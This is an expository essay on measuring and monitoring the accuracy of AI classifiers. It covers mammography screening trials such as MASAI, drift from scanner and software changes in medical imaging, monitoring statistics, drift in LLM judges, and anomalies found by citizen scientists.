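Computer-aided detection is software that marks suspicious spots on a mammogram for a radiologist to consider. The US Food and Drug Administration approved it in 1998 after promising results on test sets of mammograms. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) reports that radiologists used it for less than 5% of US screening mammograms by 2001, and for 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms by 2008. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, had raised its payment for the software in 2002.

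A network of US registries links mammograms to cancer diagnoses. A mammogram counts as a miss if a radiologist read it as normal and doctors diagnosed cancer within a year. Seven of 43 facilities in three states adopted the software between 1998 and 2002, so researchers could compare their results before and after. Lehman and colleagues later compared digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009, 495,818 read with the software and 129,807 read without it.

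| | Early adopters, before | Early adopters, after | 2003–2009, without | 2003–2009, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall rate | 10.1% | 13.2% | 9.1% | 8.7% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 | 4.10 | 4.06 |
| Of these, cancers confined to the milk ducts | 1.17 | 1.57 | 0.95 | 1.19 |

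At facilities that adopted the software early, recalls rose by nearly a third and biopsies by a fifth, but the number of cancers found barely changed. The rise in sensitivity could have been due to chance, because only 156 women screened with the software had cancer. If the measured rise was real, finding one more cancer meant recalling about 157 more women and doing about 15 more biopsies. A larger analysis of 1.6 million mammograms, which NEJM Clinician summarises, found a smaller drop in specificity, of half a percentage point, and no change in sensitivity.

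The extra recalls had disappeared by the time the digital mammograms were taken, but sensitivity was still no higher with the software. Women whose mammograms were read with the software had slightly more cancers diagnosed in the year after a normal result (0.76 per 1,000 mammograms, compared with 0.62 without it), but this difference could also have been due to chance.

Lehman and colleagues also examined 107 radiologists who had read some mammograms with the software and some without. Their sensitivity was 83.3% with it and 89.6% without. Comparing radiologists with themselves removes the effect of differences in skill between them. But some had used the software at one site and not at another, and radiologists may have used it more for difficult images. The researchers advise caution because this was a subgroup analysis, and its margin of error was wide.

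The number of false marks is one likely reason why a tool that could find cancers did not help radiologists find more. Lehman and colleagues consider an optimistic case in which the software raises sensitivity by 20%. For every 1,000 women, it would then reveal about one cancer that would otherwise be missed, but it would also mark 2,000 to 4,000 harmless spots. The radiologist has to dismiss nearly all the marks without dismissing the one on the missed cancer. A test set with many cancers makes this look much easier than it is in screening.

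Radiologists may also be less likely to report a visible cancer if the software has not marked it, as an earlier experiment found for lesions without calcium deposits. This would be a form of automation bias, in which people take the absence of a mark as a sign that there is no cancer. However, a large study of digital mammograms concluded that the marks hardly influenced radiologists. Either account could explain the lack of benefit, but they call for different remedies. Radiologists who ignore the marks need better software or better reasons to trust it, while those who rely on them need to search the image before seeing them.

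The software seemed to find more cancers confined to the milk ducts, perhaps because it was good at spotting calcium deposits. Some of these cancers would never have spread, so finding more of them may help patients less than one would expect from the number found.

*Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008), a randomised trial in England, reached the more positive conclusion that one radiologist with the software could be an alternative to two radiologists. This is consistent with the US results, because the US studies tested whether software improves a radiologist's reading, while the English trial tested whether it could make up for removing a second radiologist.

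### The MASAI trial

Swedish researchers asked a similar question about newer software in a trial called MASAI. Lund University notes that two breast radiologists usually read each mammogram and that these specialists are in short supply. In the AI group, the software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

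The final results appeared in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues). The researchers had randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading and excluded 19 from the analysis. According to ecancer, AI support reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44% in an earlier analysis. That is about 1.1 readings per examination instead of 2.

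The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, meaning cancers diagnosed between a normal screening result and the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

MASAI supports dropping the second reader for examinations that the software classifies as low-risk, when the first reader can see the software's marks. It is not evidence that software can screen women alone, because a person still read every mammogram. The trial also cannot separate the effect of the marks from the effect of choosing who gets a second reading, because the software did both for every woman in the AI group.

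### Interval cancers as delayed ground truth

Interval cancers usually come to light because a woman later notices a symptom, not because another reader looks at the same mammogram again, so they can reveal cancers that both people and software overlooked. This evidence takes years to collect. MASAI enrolled women from April 2021 to December 2022, and the researchers then had to wait two years for any interval cancers to appear.

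The rate of interval cancers is only an approximate measure of missed cancers. Some interval cancers were too small to see at screening, or did not yet exist, and grew quickly afterwards. Some missed tumours grow so slowly that they don't appear within two years. The rate is still useful in a randomised trial, because fast-growing tumours should be about equally common in both groups, so a large enough difference in the rate is due to how the groups were screened.

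Finding more cancers at screening is not necessarily an improvement, because some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm. The interval cancer rate also helps with this problem, because it should fall if screening finds tumours earlier that would otherwise have caused symptoms before the next round.

In MASAI, sensitivity was 80.5% in the AI group and 73.8% in the control group. Researchers calculated it as the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total number of screening and interval cancers. The published rates imply about 338 screening cancers and 82 interval cancers in the AI group, and 262 and 93 in the control group. If the AI group had also had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would still have been 78%, so most of the improvement came from finding more cancers at screening.

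The AI group had about 65 more known cancers in total. Random assignment should have given both groups roughly the same number of tumours, so the control group probably still had many undetected ones. If these turn up at the next screening, AI support found similar cancers earlier, which may have helped the women, but if they never cause trouble, some women in the AI group had unnecessary treatment. The gain in sensitivity was in invasive cancers, not in those confined to the ducts, which makes earlier detection a more plausible explanation than it was for the older US software. Medical Dialogues' *AI-Supported Mammography detected more cancers during screening* quotes Kristina Lång, one of the trial's researchers, as saying that studies of future screening rounds are still needed.

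### The meaning of non-inferiority

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a set margin. The researchers chose a margin of 20% for interval cancers. The interval cancer rate with the AI-supported method was 0.88 times the rate with the old one (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper limit was below 1.20, so the AI-supported method passed.

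The result makes it unlikely that AI support increases interval cancers by more than 18%, but does not establish that the rates are equal or that AI support reduces them. For a million women screened, at a control rate of 1.76 per 1,000, the best estimate is about 210 fewer interval cancers with AI support, but the trial's data are compatible with anything from about 620 fewer to 320 more.

News reports often presented the best estimate as an established benefit. ecancer reported that AI support reduced cancer diagnoses in the following years by 12%, but the difference was 11 cancers among more than 100,000 women, which could easily be chance. *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) reports a 16% lower rate of invasive interval cancers, based on 75 in the AI group and 89 in the control group. The researchers reported this comparison only descriptively.

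The margin is a judgement about how much harm is acceptable in return for benefits such as a lower workload. It resembles the allowance ε in the alternative annotator test for AI judges, but MASAI's margin is expressed in cancers, which makes it easier for patients and health services to argue about. An AI judge can pass with an ε of 0.2 even if nobody knows how much harm the extra disagreement would cause.

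A larger trial could give a clearer answer. England has begun one with nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reported in December that recruitment was under way. If a trial of this size had two equal groups and the same interval cancer rates as MASAI, the 95% interval for the ratio of those rates would narrow to about 0.78 to 0.99, just enough to distinguish a 12% reduction from no change.

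### Later versions, other sites and long-term skill

MASAI tested version 1.7.0 of the program Transpara. Hospitals that buy the program now may get a later version, which could be better on average but still miss some cancers that the tested version caught. Repeating a five-year trial for each update would be impractical, since the next version would usually arrive before the results. Hospitals can test a new version on stored mammograms from women whose later diagnoses are known. Such a test shows which examinations the new version would score differently, but not how radiologists would respond to its marks.

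Results may also differ between sites. In the Scottish smear evaluation, the share of manually read samples reported as low-grade ranged from 4.48% to 9.18% across six laboratories. Laboratories that differ this much without a machine may also differ in how well they work with one. Equipment, patients and the number of radiologists who usually read each image vary too, so a trial in a programme with two readers is poor evidence about a programme that has always had one.

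Trials are also too short to show how working with the software affects doctors' skills. MASAI enrolled women over about 20 months, and its radiologists had learned their job before it began. Radiologists who train with the software from the start may develop different habits. Colonoscopy studies have examined the effect on skills more directly, by testing doctors without the software after they had worked with it.

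### An equivalent outcome for AI judges

For an AI judge, the equivalent of an interval cancer would be a failure in an output it had approved, discovered later by some means that does not depend on the judge. Computer code is the easiest case. A company could randomly assign code changes to human reviewers or an AI judge, and count how many approved changes cause a fault in the next six months. The people who trace each fault to a change should not know who reviewed it. The company should also count how many good changes the human reviewers and the AI judge each rejected, since a judge that approves almost nothing would let few faults through.

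If about 2 in 1,000 approved changes caused a fault, the company would need roughly 50,000 changes in each group to match MASAI's precision. A large software company could reach that number much sooner than a screening programme could recruit as many women. Detecting the failures would be harder. Sweden can find most interval cancers because women with symptoms go to a doctor and the diagnosis enters a register, but no register links a chatbot's bad advice to a user's later problems.

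MAVARIC offers a cheaper design that does not depend on failures surfacing by themselves. People and an AI judge would independently assess the same outputs, and specialists would thoroughly investigate any output that either had flagged. They might spend days testing code, or check every source in a factual report. This would show whether people or the judge caught more real problems, though not how many both had missed. It would also reveal a judge that approves outputs as often as people do but flags the wrong ones. The specialists' investigation has to be much more reliable than either assessment, as a biopsy is more reliable than a smear, and for some outputs no such investigation exists yet.

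Outcomes are even harder to study when developers use a judge to train a model, because the judge's scores affect everything the model later produces. Randomising individual answers would not capture this effect, so developers would have to train several otherwise identical models, some with human ratings and some with the judge's, and compare how often each kind fails in use. This would be very expensive for the largest models, and with only a few models in each group, a difference in failure rates could be due to chance variation between training runs.

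## Detecting drift in classifiers in routine use

A trial tests one version of a classifier on the equipment and patients of its time. A hospital may then use the classifier for years, while the equipment, the patients and the software all change. Most of the evidence on how these changes affect classifiers comes from researchers who ran one on stored images, or on new images without using its scores in patient care.

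### Changes in the inputs, the classifier and the labels

A classifier's inputs change when a clinic buys a new scanner or starts screening a different group of people. A classifier trained on images from one scanner may give slightly higher scores to every image from another, so that more images of healthy people cross the threshold.

The classifier changes when its manufacturer updates it. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of Transpara, the program used in the MASAI trial, on the same 117,709 Norwegian screening examinations. Each version gave its top score, 10, to roughly a tenth of the examinations. The older version, which MASAI had tested, gave a 10 to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and the newer version gave a 10 to 93.5%. This is a clear improvement, but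 11 of the 737 cancers lost their top score while 58 gained it.

The old version gave the top score of 10 to 90 of 200 interval cancers and the new version to 89, but 24 cancers lost the top score and 23 gained it. In a programme like MASAI's, where only examinations scored 10 get a second reader, the update would have changed whether 47 of the 200 got one.

The labels change when people start using a category differently. *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting* (Browning, Colling and colleagues, 2026) followed three English hospitals as they introduced a program that helps pathologists report prostate biopsies. One diagnosis, atypical small acinar proliferation, covers small groups of glands that look suspicious but are not clearly cancer. It has no sharp criteria, and its share of cases ranged from 2.9% to 9.2% across the hospitals and phases of the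 study. At one hospital, the share was 6.0% before the program was introduced, 9.2% in a later phase and 3.9% in the last.

The study counted this diagnosis, like cancer, as positive. In the last phase, all six positive cases that the program missed had this diagnosis. The program's measured sensitivity can therefore change if pathologists make the diagnosis more or less often, even if the program and the tissue stay the same.

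### Google's mammography program in London

Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested a Google program meant to replace one of the two readers in British breast screening. They first ran it on past mammograms of 115,973 women from five screening services, mostly from 2015 and 2016. They counted every cancer that doctors diagnosed within 39 months, including some that may not have been visible at screening, so sensitivity looks low for both the program and the human readers. The program caught 54.1% of these cancers and the first human reader caught 43.7%. The program's specificity was 94.3%, compared with 95.2% for the first reader. It would have recalled 6.5% of the women, compared with 5.5% for the first reader. In a simulation where the program replaced the second reader, total reading time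 fell by 32% and the screening services found at least 17.7% more cancers.

The researchers then ran the program at 12 screening sites in London, which belong to two of the five services. From late November 2023 to early February 2024 it scored new mammograms as they arrived, but the scores did not affect who was recalled. The researchers had set a separate threshold for each service using older images from that service.

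After about two weeks, the team looked at the first results. They didn't yet know which women had cancer, so they compared the proportions of women that the program and the first readers marked for recall. The program's proportion was about three times the readers' at one service and more than twice the readers' at the other. The team raised both thresholds and carried on.

| | Program, first threshold | First reader, same weeks | Program, new threshold | First reader, same weeks |
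|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service 1 | 11.3% | 3.8% | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| Service 2 | 12.3% | 5.3% | 10.0% | 4.7% |

The program was meant to recall at most 2 percentage points more women than the first reader. With the new threshold, it narrowly met this target at service 1, but at service 2 it still recalled 5.3 percentage points more women than the reader.

The program could still tell cancers from normal mammograms. Given one random breast with cancer and one without, it scored the one with cancer higher about 98% of the time, the same as on the old images. Its scores had risen but their order had stayed much the same, and a new threshold can correct that kind of drift. However, this check counted only cancers that the ordinary screening process had found. If the program alone flagged a woman, nobody recalled her, so any cancer she had would count as a false alarm. Running the program silently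 protects women from a badly set threshold, but it can't show how many extra cancers the program would have found.

Kelly and colleagues suggest several causes. The services had newer mammography machines than in 2016, the human readers had become more specific (especially at service 2), and the mix of women differed. A difference between machines was already visible in the past mammograms. On images from a newer Hologic model, the program would have recalled 10.9% of women, compared with 6.3% on the older model. But the newer model had taken only 4% of the images, so it hardly affected the overall recall rate of 6.5%. The overall rate from 2016 was therefore a poor guide to how often the program would recall women on the machines used in 2023.

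A recall rate two or three times too high is easy to see within two weeks, but week-to-week variation hid smaller shifts. In the last four weeks, service 1 contributed about 465 women a week. With a true recall rate of 6.7%, chance alone would put most weekly figures between about 4.4% and 9.0%, so a lasting rise to 8% would not stand out in any one week. The women also differed from week to week, and more of those screened after the threshold change had cancer. The first readers' recall rate rose by 0.9 percentage points at one service and fell by 0.6 at the other, although the threshold change did not apply to them.

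### Upgrades and machines that change the scores

A clinic's images can also change even if it buys nothing new. In the Grampian region of Scotland, researchers ran another commercial program, Mia, on 55,916 screening examinations from 2016 to 2019. At the manufacturer's standard threshold, Mia would have recalled 47.7% of the women, compared with the 5.0% recalled by the screening service. The manufacturer had not tried Mia on this model of mammography machine before, so it used part of the Scottish data to set a local threshold.

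With the local threshold in place, the researchers noticed that the monthly recall rate jumped from 8–13% to 24–39% on each of four mammography machines and then stayed high. Information stored with the images showed that each jump coincided with an upgrade of that machine's software. Mia itself had not changed. The jumps came on different dates, so a change in the women screened or the season is an unlikely explanation.

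The upgrade hardly affected the radiologists' performance. The first reader's sensitivity went from 85.4% to 87.9%, and specificity from 95.1% to 95.6%. People adjust to slightly different images without thinking, so the staff had no reason to suspect that the upgrade would affect the program so strongly. Using a higher threshold for images taken after the upgrade than for those taken before it reduced the program's recall rate to 13.0%, and the program still flagged 91.4% of the cancers found at screening.

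A new threshold isn't always enough. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, ran a third program on 22,673 mammograms from a Swiss screening programme that used machines from Siemens, GE and Philips. The program gives each mammogram a score of up to 100, and the best single threshold for all the machines was 23.

| | Siemens | GE | Philips |
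|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, single threshold | 23.5% | 22.7% | 5.0% |
| Sensitivity, single threshold | 90.5% | 90.5% | 65.7% |
| Best threshold for the machine | 37 | 30 | 16 |
| Flagged, own threshold | 12.9% | 17.2% | 8.4% |
| Sensitivity, own threshold | 87.8% | 90.5% | 77.1% |

With the single threshold, the program missed 16 of the 115 cancers that radiologists had found at screening, and 12 of these 16 were on Philips images. A separate threshold for Philips recovered only some of them. The radiologists had caught 33 of the 35 known cancers on the Philips machines, so the images were clear enough for people to read. According to an executive of the company that makes the program, its training images came mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines, which may be why it did poorly on Philips images. With only 35 cancers, the margin of error is wide, and the researchers chose the thresholds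 on the same images they used to test them, so the real gain from separate thresholds is probably smaller. Still, they seem right to suggest that a clinic should perhaps not use the program on some machines.

The Swiss figures also show that judging a program by how many people it flags can be misleading. On the Philips machines, the program flagged 5.0% of women and the radiologists had recalled 3.7%, so it would have looked well adjusted. The machines on which it flagged more than a fifth of women would have drawn attention first, although it missed far fewer cancers on them.

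### Colour and tissue in pathology

Pathology has further sources of variation. A laboratory stains each slice of tissue and then scans the slide. The image depends on the chemicals, the scanner and its settings, and its colours can shift as parts of the scanner wear out.

Ji, Salmon and colleagues (2025), in *Physical Color Calibration of Digital Pathology Scanners*, tried to remove the variation caused by the scanner. On each scanner, they scanned a slide with patches of dyed material whose true colours the manufacturer had measured. They worked out how the scanner distorted those colours and reversed the distortion in its images of real tissue. They then trained a program on 3,651 prostate biopsies from one scanner, with and without this calibration, and tested it at three hospitals that used other scanners.

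Agreement with the pathologists' grades, measured by chance-corrected κ, rose from 0.354 to 0.738 at Karolinska University Hospital in Stockholm, from 0.439 to 0.619 in Stavanger and from 0.423 to 0.452 in Aarhus. The same pathologist graded the training biopsies and those from Karolinska, while local pathologists graded the others. Some of the remaining disagreement in Stavanger and Aarhus may therefore come from different grading habits, which colour correction cannot remove.

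At Karolinska, calibration improved the program's grading and raised its sensitivity for cancer from 95.5% to 98.7%, but lowered its specificity from 98.7% to 81.3%. The program caught about five more cancers and wrongly flagged 13 more of the 75 benign samples. A laboratory that adopts calibration therefore has to check its threshold again, as it would after any other change to the images.

Ji and colleagues also tested a program built on a much larger model already trained on a wide variety of unlabelled slides. At Karolinska it reached 0.739 without calibration and 0.760 with it, so its performance there came mostly from the varied training. Calibration still made a useful difference in Stavanger, where it raised the result from 0.547 to 0.670.

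Inputs can change in tissue structure as well as colour. Flannery, Sandler and colleagues (2025), in *Stress testing deep learning models for prostate cancer detection*, trained one model on needle biopsies and another on slices of whole prostates removed in surgery. All the samples came from the same institution and scanner, and the researchers evened out differences in staining. They cut the images into small tiles and scored each model with F1, a measure that is 1 if the model finds every cancerous tile without false alarms. Each model scored above 0.88 on its own kind of sample and below 0.65 on the other kind. The biopsy model had trouble with glands that looked open, and the whole-prostate model had trouble with glands that looked closed.

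The training sets were small, with 50 biopsies and 100 prostates, and a model trained on more tissue might cope better. But a pathologist would regard both kinds of sample as showing the same cancer in the same organ, and a hospital could easily assume that a program approved for one would work on the other. Before training, the researchers had also mapped the images by similarity to make sure that the two kinds did not form separate clusters. A similar automatic check might not have detected that someone was using the biopsy model on whole prostates.

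### Ways to monitor a classifier

Hospitals have several ways to watch for drift, and each can miss something that another would catch.

A fixed reference set is a collection of images with known answers that the hospital keeps and runs through the classifier again after every update. British mammogram readers already take regular tests of this kind in a scheme called PERFORMS. AuntMinnie's *AI on par with breast radiologists for reading test cases* reports that researchers gave the test to a program and proposed checking AI regularly in the same way. *Monitoring AI Software Updates in Mammography* describes a later study that tested successive versions of a program this way. The images never change, so any change in the results must come from the classifier. For the same reason, the test can't detect drift caused by a new scanner or a new kind of patient.

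Laboratories can get round this by scanning the same slides on the old and new scanners and comparing the program's answers. Nathan Silberman, lead author of recommendations by the Digital Pathology Association, supports such comparisons because testing a program from scratch for every scanner would take too much work (interview in Allerton, 2026, *Is Your Pathology AI Really Ready?*). A clinic can't do the same with mammograms without exposing women to a second dose of X-rays.

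Output rates, such as the share of people the classifier flags, are available within days and need no labels. They revealed the problems in London and Grampian, but they don't show when a classifier flags the wrong people if it still flags the right number.

Input statistics cover the brightness and colours of the images, the model of the machine and the version of its software. They can explain a jump in the output rate, as the stored information did in Grampian, or give warning before it happens. In *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), the Royal College of Radiologists asks British departments to list their AI products with the current version of each, and to be especially watchful after any change to a program, a scanner or the software that processes its images. Such a list takes almost no effort to keep. But many changes in the inputs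 are harmless, and a department that investigates every one will soon stop taking the alarms seriously.

Finally, people can keep reading some or all current cases without seeing the classifier's answer. This is the most expensive method and the only one that measures errors on today's patients. If the classifier and the readers start to disagree more, either may have changed. Asking the readers to relabel some old cases helps to tell which.

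| Method | New scanner or patients | New version of the classifier | Changed use of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reference set | Missed | Detected | Detected only if people label it again |
| Output rates | Detected if the rate moves | Detected if the rate moves | Missed |
| Input statistics | Detected if the measured properties change | Missed | Missed |
| Independent human reading | Detected | Detected | Appears as more disagreement |

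### How many cases it takes to notice

How soon a hospital notices drift depends on how many cases it needs to tell a real change from chance. Suppose a rate has long been p and has now become q. The number of cases needed is about

n = (1.96 × √(p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(q(1 − q)))² / (q − p)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of noticing the change if it is real. For a recall rate that rises from 5% to 6%, this gives

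n = (1.96 × 0.218 + 0.84 × 0.237)² / 0.01² ≈ 3,900 women.

Detecting a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80% requires a sample of only 86 women, but all of them must have confirmed cancer. If 8 in 1,000 screened women have cancer, the service has to screen about 10,750 women to find that many.

| Change | Cases needed | Women to screen |
|---|---|---|
| Recall rate, 5% to 10% | 185 women | 185 |
| Recall rate, 5% to 7% | 1,030 women | 1,030 |
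| Recall rate, 5% to 6% | 3,900 women | 3,900 |
| Sensitivity, 90% to 70% | 24 cancers | 3,000 |
| Sensitivity, 90% to 80% | 86 cancers | 10,750 |
| Sensitivity, 90% to 85% | 316 cancers | 39,500 |

A service that screens 1,000 women a week would need about four weeks to notice the one-point rise in recalls and eleven weeks to notice the ten-point fall in sensitivity. In those eleven weeks the classifier would miss about nine cancers that it would have caught before the fall. The true delay would be longer because the service also has to wait for biopsy results, and much longer if it counts interval cancers.

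The calculation is also optimistic in other ways. It assumes that the old rate is known exactly and that the women screened are similar from week to week, which was not true in London. It also treats all women as one group. Kelly and colleagues estimate that checking the program's sensitivity to within 5 percentage points in a single group, such as one ethnic minority, takes 150 to 200 cancers found at screening. They put this at 10,000 to 15,000 examinations, but at 8 cancers per 1,000 it would take about 19,000 to 25,000 in that group alone. Their two months at two services were far too short for this.

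The formula also describes a single test, whereas a hospital wants to keep watching. If it ran a fresh test at the 5% level every week, it would get two or three false alarms a year. Factories solved a similar problem long ago with the cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which adds up small deviations until they amount to something:

new total = old total + this week's rate − expected rate − allowance

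with the total set back to zero whenever it would become negative. The hospital investigates when the total passes a chosen limit.

Suppose a programme screens 1,000 women a week, with an expected recall rate of 5%, an allowance of 0.5 points and an alarm limit of 3 points. The recall rates over six weeks are 5.4%, 6.2%, 5.9%, 6.3%, 6.1% and 6.2%. No single week's rate is unusual enough to rule out chance. However, the running total of the excess over 5.5%, which cannot fall below zero, is 0, 0.7, 1.1, 1.9, 2.5 and then 3.2 points, so the alarm goes off in the sixth week.

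With these settings, a lasting rise of one point sets off the alarm after about seven weeks on average, and false alarms are decades apart if the weeks differ only by chance. Lowering the limit to 2 points shortens the delay to about five weeks but brings a false alarm every six or seven years. Real weeks vary by more than chance, so false alarms would be more frequent in practice. Sahiner (2024) studied this trade-off for mammography software, using simulations and deliberately filtered mammograms. Prathapan, Samala and colleagues (2026) also use these charts in *Detecting Performance Drift in AI Models for Medical Image Analysis*.

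### Labels made with the machine's help

Estimating a classifier's sensitivity requires someone to find the cancers it missed. If that person has already seen the classifier's answer, its mistakes can become part of the labels.

Suppose 100 screened women have cancer. The classifier flags 80 of them, and biopsies confirm all 80. A radiologist who reads the images without seeing the classifier's answers would find 90% of the other 20, or 18. The hospital then knows of 98 cancers and calculates the classifier's sensitivity as 80 / 98, or 82%, close to the true 80%. If the radiologist sees the classifier's answers and dismisses half of those 18 cancers because the classifier didn't flag them, the hospital knows of only 89 cancers and calculates a sensitivity of 90%. The table shows how these estimates change if the true sensitivity then falls to 60%.

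| The radiologist | Measured sensitivity, true value 80% | Measured sensitivity, true value 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Reads without seeing the classifier's answer | 82% | 63% |
| Drops half of the cancers that the classifier missed | 90% | 77% |
| Always accepts a negative answer | 100% | 100% |

Automation bias makes the classifier look better and the drift look smaller. In the last row, the monitor shows a perfect score even though it has stopped working. Interval cancers would eventually expose the problem, but only after the delay that monitoring is supposed to avoid.

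In the English prostate study, the program could have influenced the labels used to measure its accuracy. Browning and colleagues calculated its sensitivity and specificity against the final diagnosis, which a pathologist had made with the program's help. This was reasonable for a study mainly of how the program affects a working laboratory, but it makes the accuracy figures hard to use as a baseline for detecting drift.

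In one phase, two of the hospitals did record the pathologist's opinion before revealing the program's. Seeing the program's answer led pathologists to change their diagnosis or grade in 21 of 386 cases, or 5.4%. Five of these changes could have affected treatment. Many of the changes were presumably improvements, so hospitals have good reason to let pathologists see the answer. They can still ask pathologists for their opinion first in a random sample of cases and keep it as a separate label.

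Recording an opinion before seeing the program's answer takes time. The third hospital gave up this phase after 11 cases because of the extra data entry and the compulsory review of disagreements. An opinion recorded beforehand isn't fully independent either, because knowing that the program will check the slide can affect it. One pathologist had seen a tiny suspicious spot, thought it was probably benign, and considered ordering another stain. Knowing that the program would look at the slide next, the pathologist expected it to flag the spot and support the request for a stain. It did, and the final diagnosis was cancer.

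The Royal College of Radiologists recommends checking AI results against pathology or the patient's final outcome where possible, and allows the radiologist's report as an alternative. A report is a much weaker standard if the radiologist could see the program's answer while writing it, so a department that uses reports needs to record whether the answer was visible. It should also exclude reports written with the answer visible from the random samples it uses to correct a classifier's average error.

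### Drift in AI judges

An AI judge can drift in the same ways. Its inputs change when developers release a new model whose answers it grades. The judge changes when its own developer updates it, and the labels change when somebody rewrites the grading instructions or hires different human evaluators.

In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how answers from newer models affect a judge's performance. They used competition mathematics problems with known solutions. A judge saw a problem with two answers from the same model, one right and one wrong, and had to choose the right one. Four older or smaller models, which solved 17–26% of the problems at the first attempt, represented past models. Five stronger and mostly newer models, which solved 42–50%, represented models released after a judge has been trained. They trained nine judges, using three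 base models and three training methods.

All nine judges did worse on newer answers when trained only on older ones, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Most of this loss seems to come from the mismatch between the answers a judge trained on and those it graded, rather than from a stronger model's wrong answers being harder to spot. When trained on newer answers instead, eight of the nine judges did better on newer answers than on older ones. Retraining on newer answers improved accuracy on them by 0.3 to 7.6 percentage points.

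The judges also did worse on problems they had not seen in training, in one case by about 10 points. Developers who check a judge only on familiar problems will therefore overrate it. All these judges were small by current standards, and many developers now use a large general model with written instructions and no special training. Such a judge may be less affected by new answers, but this would need testing.

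Replacing a judge creates a different problem, because the new judge grades old answers differently. When Singh and colleagues regraded the older answers with the retrained judges, accuracy changed by between −3.3 and +2.1 points compared with the judges they replaced. Such changes can be as large as the difference between two successive models.

Suppose a developer's old judge passed 70% of the answers from last year's model, and a new judge passes 74% of the answers from this year's. The new model seems to be 4 points better. But if the new judge also passes 73% of last year's answers, 3 of the 4 points came from changing the judge. Developers can check for this by keeping the old answers and grading both sets with both judges. They can do this in an afternoon, while a hospital needs years to collect new outcomes for a new program. Developers who use a judge through another company's service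 need to make the comparison before that company withdraws the old version.

Developers also usually know when their own model has changed, whereas the researchers in Grampian traced the jump in recalls to a software upgrade only after the jump appeared in the results. Developers can therefore plan a new check for each release. But releases are frequent and serious failures are rare. If 1 in 1,000 answers is dangerous, finding the 86 confirmed cases needed to detect a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80% would take about 86,000 answers, and somebody would have to label them all without relying on the judge. A set of 86 planted failures could test for the same fall in minutes, provided developers replace them as their models start to fail in new ways.

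## Unusual cases and who noticed them

Drift shows up as a change in some rate, but a single item that fits none of a classifier's classes hardly changes any rate. Planted-answer tests can miss such items too, because they contain only the failures that somebody thought to plant. Most of what researchers know about these items comes from case reports, which describe something that a person found or overlooked. A case report can prove that a kind of failure happens, and often explains how, but it can't show how often because nobody knows how many similar cases went unnoticed.

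### Discoveries by volunteers

The first Galaxy Zoo gave volunteers buttons for spirals, ellipticals, mergers and "star/don't know". A few weeks after it opened in 2007, Hanny van Arkel, a Dutch schoolteacher, asked on the project's forum about a strange patch of light beside a spiral galaxy. Lintott and colleagues reported in 2009 that the object, now called Hanny's Voorwerp (Dutch for "object"), is a cloud of hot, glowing gas. They could see nothing nearby bright enough to make it glow, so they argued that the galaxy's centre had once been a quasar, an extremely bright source powered by a black hole, and that light from that earlier period was still illuminating the cloud.

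*Galaxy Zoo: Morphological Classification and Citizen Science* (Fortson, Masters and colleagues, 2011) notes that other volunteers saw the object before van Arkel, but none asked about it. They presumably classified the image and moved on. The cloud also stood out in the survey's measurements because it was clearly visible in only one of five colour filters, but nobody had searched the measurements for objects like that. Astronomers did so after the discovery and found more than forty similar clouds, according to *Ideas for Citizen Science in Astronomy* (2014).

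Volunteers also used the forum to collect over a hundred small, round, bright green objects, which they called peas. Each picture linked to the object's spectrum, where the volunteers noticed that the peas shared an unusually strong signal from oxygen. Cardamone, Schawinski and colleagues (2009), in *Galaxy Zoo Green Peas*, used the volunteers' collection to define a colour rule, and with it found 251 peas in the survey. Most of those they could analyse in detail were small galaxies forming stars very fast. The survey's software had classed 215 of the 251 as stars, because they looked like points of light.

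The colour rule also gave a rough estimate of how common peas are. About five objects per square degree of sky matched it, but about three of those were probably distant quasars, which leaves about two peas. The forum collection could not have provided this estimate because it contained whatever volunteers happened to find.

A third discovery came from Planet Hunters, where volunteers looked at 30-day stretches of the Kepler telescope's brightness records. Boyajian, LaCourse and colleagues (2015), in *Planet Hunters X. KIC 8462852*, describe a star that volunteers had called "bizarre" after the first few months of data. It later dimmed several times, once by more than 20%, in dips of irregular shape and timing. Kepler's software searched only for regular dips. (Irregular timing also led the Robovetter to reject a confirmed planet.)

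Boyajian's team then searched for any star that had dimmed by more than 10% for at least an hour and a half. According to *The Ĝ Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2015), the search found over 1,000 objects, and when people looked at the records, all but Boyajian's star were eclipsing pairs or heavily spotted stars. A very simple rule was enough to pick out the star, but the astronomers wrote it after volunteers had shown them what to look for, and somebody still had to inspect the results. *A Search for Analogs of KIC 8462852 (Boyajian's Star)* (2021) looked for more stars of this kind because a single one is hard to learn from, and noted that no explanation so far was fully satisfactory.

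All three stories are successes, which is why people tell them. Nobody has a list of the odd objects that volunteers clicked past.

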